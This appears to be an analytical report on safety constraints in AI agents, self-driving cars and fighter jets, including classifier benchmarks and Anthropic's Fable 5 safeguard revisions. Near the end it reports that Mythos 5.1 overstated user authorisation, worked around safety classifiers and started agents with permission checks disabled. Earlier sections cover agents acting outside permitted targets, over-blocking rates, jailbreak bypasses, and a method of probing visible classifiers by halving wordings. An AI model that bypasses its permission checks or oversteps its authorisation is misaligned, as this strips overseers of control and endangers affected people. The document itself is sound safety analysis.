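Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users choose the mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work, which may explain some of the difference. For example, a Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when a session affects production systems.

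### Why an independent test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave some doubt about what the agent may change. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar jobs belong to other people. The answer key lists which items the agent may change.

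The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, about 20%.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list that recorded them. The classifier did not check these edits because the list was inside the project folder, and they accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Ji and colleagues think the agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier. Anthropic's reason for not checking edits works for source code, but an edit to a file that controls a live system can take effect before anyone reviews it.

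Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70%. Ji and colleagues say that this rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two tests used very different cases. Anthropic's test used 52 actions that an employee had rejected or somebody had later flagged, so a person had already recognised each one as a problem. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the command to delete one looks just like the command to delete the other.

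The table compares the tests of Claude Code's auto mode. The last row comes from a November retest in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and includes only actions the classifier checked.

| Test | Dangerous or forbidden actions | Missed | Harmless or permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
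| Anthropic's real cases | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| AmPermBench, April, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| AmPermBench, April, checked actions only | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| AmPermBench, November, checked actions only | 24 | 54% | 37% |

The apparent improvement between April and November is uncertain. The classifier originally missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions. When Yang and colleagues gave it the same 24 actions in two later experiments, it missed 10 and then 16. None of these studies gave the ambiguous actions to human reviewers, so they do not show whether people would do better than the classifier.

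### Stating what the agent may change

The retest also covered OpenAI's Codex, which missed 93% of forbidden actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which missed 80%. Yang and colleagues then looked for the information each checker would have needed. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three agents, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files, while the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files.

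It is fair to count the misses on AmPermBench against auto mode. A checker cannot apply a rule it has not received, but it can block an action until the user confirms the target, and Anthropic describes auto mode as doing this. Anthropic's examples of what the classifier should stop are very close to AmPermBench's tasks. They include an agent that deletes shared branches after a vague request to clean up, and one that guesses which job the user wants to cancel.

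A stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Qwen Code's missed 25 of 35 with its usual model and 26 with the stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the software treats as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

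Results were much better when the researchers resubmitted the same actions with one sentence added to each request. The sentence stated the limits, such as deleting only files that belonged to a named user, a named project and the development system.

| Agent | Forbidden actions missed: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
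| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both errors fell, so this refined the constraint. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action, and Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks instead of 25%.

Some misses remained because a checker identified the limit but did not enforce it. In one run, Codex rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

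The researchers took the limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own, and many may not want to commit in advance. In Yan's experiment, participants chose *ask* for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to the prompts that the rules could have replaced. Firm limits may be easier to set when they cover a few actions that the user never wants an agent to take alone. Engineers at Nuro forbid commands that delete whole folders, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck that he does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

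## Accident and incident records from cars and aircraft

Cars and aircraft offer unusually detailed records of what happens when designers want a machine to be less cautious or to interrupt people less. After a fatal crash, government investigators publish which safety limits the company had changed and the reasons it gave. The public rarely learns this much about why the checks failed when a coding agent deletes the wrong files.

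### The fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

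Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert. The delay provided more sensor data, but a car travelling at 43 mph covers 19 metres in that time.

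If the emergency continued, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even when braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
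| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | It switched between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
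| 1.2 | 43 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, and began the one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 41 | The wait ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator began to steer |

Two other flaws had already used up most of the available time. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered this and trained for it.

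The wait probably mattered less than these flaws. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking immediately but kept to its limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to between 20 and 25 mph.

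### The protections Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. They were turned off to avoid conflicts with Uber's system, not because of false alarms. Uber and Volvo told investigators that Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

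Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

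Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one in autumn 2017. Until then, one employee watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

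The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who had taken drugs and was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not list the wait before braking among these causes. The NTSB wrote that such a pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

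The case fits Rasmussen's warning about layered defences. The engineers relied on the operator when they delayed the brakes, while the company made each operator's job harder and rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing them. Each change had its own reason, but together they left one distracted person as the last protection.

Uber's record before the crash would not have revealed the danger. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and in none of the 37 crashes and incidents the company had recorded since September 2016 had one of them hit a pedestrian. By the formula given earlier, 50,000 trips without such a crash rule out only rates above about 1 in 17,000 trips.

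When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It also kept Volvo's systems on, having fixed the incompatibility by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on which system's brake commands should take priority. Engineers shortened the one-second wait in stages, checking for false alarms, and then removed the wait entirely. They also improved the software's predictions. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

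Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. Stopping from 25 mph takes less than a third of the distance needed at 45, so this result does not show that the car could have operated without the wait at the higher speed.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced a more everyday problem with caution. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, who said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy streets, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. In an extract published by Human Progress, one passenger described getting stuck for several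 minutes behind a double-parked car. She had avoided taking Waymos downtown, but now found that they manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver.

SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that by June the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as many human drivers do. In December, an interview on the radio station WUKY (2025) described abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

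These accounts do not show whether Waymo refined its limits by predicting pedestrians' movements better or loosened them by accepting smaller gaps. Some of the old caution may have been dangerous, because a car stopped in a traffic lane forces others to drive around it.

In December 2025, Waymo said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A single ratio cannot show whether the rate rose or fell when the cars' driving style changed. It also leaves out near misses and traffic violations that hurt nobody.

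### Passing stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel stopped for a school bus in Atlanta that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. Partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before.

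Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

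By this account, a software change unintentionally weakened the rule about school buses. The software already weighed that rule against a feature meant to keep traffic moving, and the change, made elsewhere in the software, caused it to favor the feature in the wrong cases. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped.

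The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road (NPR, 2025). Late that month, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo declined to suspend its service because it believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

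Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three incidents after every car had it. By late January 2026, the Austin total was 23, according to Education Week (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, Waymo's explanation cannot account for all of them.

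One incident after the update had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Despite the car's cautious behavior, it depended, like the coding agents in the previous section, on a person who made a mistake.

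### The federal investigations and what they have found

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. When it published preliminary facts in March, it had not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished the recall update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA closed its first investigation and replaced it with this one. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle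 enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

The update did not eliminate the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after it. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the next nine months of school, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 3.

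A separate NHTSA investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, and Waymo reported minor injuries.

No official finding links the school-bus violations to Waymo's more assertive driving, and Waymo's recall filing does not mention the change in style. Outside critics have questioned the new style more generally. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argued that it undermines Waymo's reputation for safety. The violations and the new style could be connected, because the feature that made cars pass school buses was, like the assertive driving, meant to avoid holding up traffic. But Waymo says the feature existed before the violations began, so the shared purpose is not evidence that one caused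 the other. To find out, investigators would need to see what else changed in the August release and why.

### A fighter jet that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force had the opposite experience with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), described in the first section. Its designers also wanted to avoid false alarms and made the system wait, but it has saved pilots' lives.

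Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that the pull-up warning usually came late or very low, and sometimes came for no reason. Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite the added systems. Her team concluded that a successful system had to be "nuisance free" and fly the recovery itself.

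Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains the two requirements ranked above preventing collisions. "Do no harm" means that the system must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. "Do not interfere" means that pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.

The system predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with the terrain below. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control.

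Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s. Once it is upright and pulling 5 g, it loses about 135 metres before it levels out, so the system can wait to take control until the jet is a little above that height. If the system took control three seconds earlier, the jet would be 300 metres higher, and the pilot might still be diving at a target on purpose.

The 1.5-second limit mentioned earlier came from flights in which pilots triggered the recovery themselves. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes this technique. Test flights in 1998 had already included more than 350 manoeuvres, such as dives at the ground and at mountainsides, partly to find out where the system might interfere with normal missions.

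Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that changes to the system since 2010 widened protection and reduced the potential for nuisance activations. These changes were to the predicted paths, the recovery manoeuvres, the altitude buffers and the pilot's controls and displays.

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014. By September 2016, the system had four confirmed saves, including an unconscious pilot whose recovery appears on video (Jackman, 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* later gave the total as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, also estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but that figure is not a measured fall in crashes.

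### Why the two delays had different results

Auto GCAS waits until the aircraft is near the edge of what control theory calls the safe set, where a recovery is still possible, and then performs the full recovery. Uber's software began its one-second wait only when the car was already outside its safe set, because avoiding the collision required more braking than the software was allowed to use. It then responded to the worst emergencies by slowing gradually.

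The aircraft's designers also had an easier detection problem. Terrain is fixed and mapped, while Uber's software had to recognise a person at night and predict where she would walk. The aircraft's system also backed up a pilot who was normally flying, whereas Uber's operator had little to do for long periods except watch, which people do badly.

Intervening at the last moment also makes the benefit visible, which helps a system keep its users' support. If Auto GCAS pulls up an unconscious pilot's aircraft just above the ground, other pilots can see from the flight data almost exactly what it prevented. A system that intervened half a minute earlier might save the same pilot, but others could reasonably believe he would have recovered by himself.

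The saves do not prove that ranking non-interference above collision avoidance made pilots safer. To prove that, we would need to know how many more pilots would have turned off a stricter system, and how many crashes it would have prevented for those who left it on. The Air Force never fielded a stricter version. Comparing the accident rate per flight hour before and after the new system arrived in 2014, as Burns did for the older warnings, would at least show how much it helped overall.

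### How cases enter the records

Accident reports overrepresent cases where loosening a safety constraint ended badly, and they cannot show how often it ends that way. The NTSB examined Uber's braking delay because a woman died. If the same delay had prevented ten needless emergency stops, no agency would have investigated, even though such stops can also be dangerous. In 25 of Uber's 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle rear-ended a test car, but the NTSB did not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking. The list of aircraft saved has the opposite bias because it contains only successes.

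The school-bus counts depend on how closely the buses are monitored. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and a city without them would probably report fewer violations even if the cars behaved the same way. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

None of these records includes a control group. Uber did not run a second fleet without the delay, and the simulations of the Tempe crash are only a partial substitute. Waymo came closest, unintentionally, in November 2025, when for twelve days some of its cars had the school-bus update and others did not. But the 12 citations Waymo knew of had come at a rate of fewer than two a week. At that rate, the whole fleet would have received only about three in twelve days, too few to show whether the update worked.

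## The launch and revision of Claude Fable 5's misuse classifiers

Anthropic made at least five changes to Claude Fable 5's safeguards between June and September 2026. It published them as it made them, whereas the public usually learns of changes to a company's safety limits only after an accident. Users wanted fewer blocks, while the US government's concerns pushed Anthropic to block more.

### Launching with a wide margin

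Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers that checked users' requests and the model's answers. The classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detected one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Software using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless its developer had turned this fallback on.

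Anthropic wrote at the launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". They covered clearly harmful requests, ambiguous requests that could serve attack or defence, and a safety margin of requests that were probably harmless. Because of the margin, a dangerous request may still trigger a classifier that underestimates the danger. A trick that fools the classifier a little may also get somebody only into the margin, not to the dangerous requests beyond it.

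A wide safety margin also let Anthropic launch sooner. A classifier can learn fairly quickly to recognise biology questions, but learning to tell vaccine research from weapons research takes many rounds of training and testing. Anthropic launched with a crude classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, then worked on a more precise one. According to Anthropic, waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for programmers who never ask about biology.

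On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the safety document published with the model, gives evidence that this was no longer enough. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Two of the other three beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggested that the model could substitute for rare expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models.

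Anthropic also published some evidence about whether harmful cybersecurity requests got past the safeguards. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. Testers in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

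### What the average left out

Anthropic's figure of under 5% is an average over all users' sessions, but outside testers encountered the safeguards far more often in some kinds of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected several of their results, and Digital Applied (2026) reported one from the system card.

| Type of use | Share that triggered the safeguards |
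|---|---|
| Users' sessions at launch | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, which combines ten tests | About 8% |
| Trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work | 20.9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a long task gives the classifiers more chances to trigger. If each step has a 1% chance of triggering them, a task with 25 steps has a 22% chance. But the subject matters more, since most of the fallbacks Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions.

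Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once using Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked questions and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, dropping the model from second place to 94th. The safeguards must have intercepted at least 37% of those questions. Biologists were paying for a model that rarely answered their questions, though programmers might hardly have noticed the constraint.

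### A safeguard that users could not see

One of the launch safeguards detected requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, and made Fable 5's help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without similar protections. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

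Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. The day after the launch, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about biology did.

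Anthropic explained its original choice of a hidden safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and so produce very few false positives.

A classifier is easier to probe when users can see whether it flagged a request. Someone who ranks 1,000 wordings of a request from bluntest to vaguest can then find the bluntest one that passes in about ten tries, by halving the range each time. If a flagged request only gets a mediocre answer, they can't be sure after any attempt whether the classifier caught it. To withstand probing, a visible classifier has to cover a wider range of wordings, which means it catches more harmless requests. An Anthropic spokesperson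 warned that users might see more false positives.

The hidden version would also have had false positives, but users could not have identified them. A researcher who got a poor answer about training software would not have known whether the model was bad at the task or had been restricted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's position, and called the hidden one damaging. Anthropic stopped hiding the block but did not remove it, although Willison wanted the company to drop the category entirely.

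Within a day, Anthropic reversed a policy that affected 0.03% of traffic, but it kept its block on almost all biology questions for two months. The shadow price of the first constraint would not have predicted how quickly it changed. Critics objected more to the policy's concealment than to any lost performance, and they had learned about it from a paragraph in a 319-page document.

### The export-control order

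On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

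Anthropic maintains that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work within the safety margin. In its tests, less capable models found the same software flaws. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but the comparison with other models does address the important question of whether Fable 5 gave anyone an ability they lacked.

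If Anthropic is right, the model went offline for almost three weeks even though the safety margin worked as intended. Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has bypassed a block on harmless work or one on dangerous work. A developer that blocks more than it needs to gives people more blocks to bypass, and must then convince others that the bypassed block wasn't important.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also highlighted this figure. Anthropic said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

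After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing defences by breaking in, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
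| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Debugging is in the last category, so the July classifier was stricter and blocked more of the work that Anthropic wanted to allow. Programmers who did no security work now had a reason to complain too.

### A better fallback

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company said it expected the model's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists one rule change, which allowed anyone to ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to request. The new rule may not explain the whole difference, since Fable 5's classifiers also had an unusually wide safety margin.

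The release also changed Fable 5, whose blocked biology requests now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. With a better fallback, users lose less from each false positive, and nobody gets more access to the stronger model. A better fallback can therefore reduce the pressure on a constraint without loosening or refining it.

Sending a dangerous request to a fallback model protects people only if that model is less useful for causing harm. On Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger, and said Opus 5 was limited in long research tasks, where the company expected most of the biological risk. If fallback models keep improving faster than the models they stand in for, they will provide less and less protection.

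### The August biology revision

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the crude biology classifier with the retrained one described in the first section, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules before retraining the classifier.

Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give health professionals more help with clinical tasks. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If the old classifier blocked nearly every biology question, the new one blocked about one in seven, which could still include most of a virologist's questions.

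*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) calls the change a loosening, while Anthropic called it an improvement, and both are partly right. Anthropic did refine the classifier, in the sense explained in the first section. But the launch version blocked almost all biology questions, so it had few chances to miss a dangerous one, and a classifier that allows most biology questions will probably miss more. Anthropic could have shown how many more by running both classifiers on the same harmful requests and publishing the two miss rates, but it did not.

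In June, when the government was worried about misses, Anthropic published a figure for how well it blocked the reported bypass. In August, when users wanted fewer false positives, it published a figure for how much those had fallen. Neither announcement included a figure for how much the other kind of error had increased.

### Fewer false blocks in Fable 5.1

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it gave evidence on both kinds of error, though only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the Fable 5.1 classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, meaning they flagged essentially every example. In a sample of traffic from older Claude models, they blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers did, though more than Opus 5's.

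Fewer false positives with no visible rise in misses is good but incomplete evidence of refining, because a test that a classifier passes perfectly cannot detect small changes in its miss rate. By the formula given earlier, even a perfect score on 300 independent examples would be consistent with a miss rate of 1%. A test of known kinds of request is also weak evidence of how a classifier handles new tricks. Anthropic therefore had an automated attacker make up to 400 calls to the model on each task, going back to try another approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. The company found no jailbreak of critical severity, but did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

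Some of the remaining reduction in blocks came from a looser rule. Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. This helps defenders, who normally have their own source code, but attackers can also read open-source code.

Anthropic's tests suggest the added risk is small. On open-source projects, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found flaws in about 80% of trials, so Fable 5.1 would give an attacker little more help in finding flaws than Opus 5 would. The models differed much more in their ability to exploit flaws. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 built a full exploit in 52% of trials and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98%. The classifiers still blocked Fable 5.1 from building exploits.

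Anthropic also says it chose a wider safety margin, apparently wider than Opus 5's, because the new model is more capable. It defines false positives here as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic deliberately put inside the margin need not count as one. A developer could then lower its false positive rate just by declaring more of its blocks intentional. The fall in blocked defensive coding is better evidence because it is measured by what the classifiers blocked in the same traffic, however the developer labels those blocks.

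The new model kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was still below the company's threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, which is usually why people reword a blocked request too.

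### Access for verified professionals

Even a better classifier cannot tell an honest request from a malicious one if both are worded the same way. Anthropic therefore also checks who is asking. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved security teams versions of Claude with fewer blocks, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology professionals. According to Axios, OpenAI similarly limited unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber capabilities to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

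Suppose the public sends a model a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier misses 15 of those. If vetting keeps out 95% of the people who would misuse the model, a million requests from vetted users would include about 5 harmful ones. Even with no classifier, the model would answer fewer harmful requests from vetted users (about 5) than from the public (15). But the calculation assumes that vetting works equally well on everyone. Anthropic is especially worried about well-resourced state programmes, which may be best able to pass as ordinary laboratories or take over a verified researcher's account.

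Applicants must pass a review and may have to wait for access. At launch, Anthropic planned to admit a small number of biology researchers in the following weeks, and told Axios it had no clear timeline for a more standardised programme. By September, life scientists in the verification programme could use Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards, but the equivalent for security teams was still to come. Organisations that join Project Glasswing, the original scheme for defenders of critical infrastructure, must also meet strict security requirements.

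Users of Fable and Mythos also give up some privacy, whether or not they are verified. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers'. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. The records help Anthropic refine the classifiers because staff can read a blocked request and see that it was harmless. When a shield blocks a robot's action, by contrast, there may never be evidence that the action was safe.

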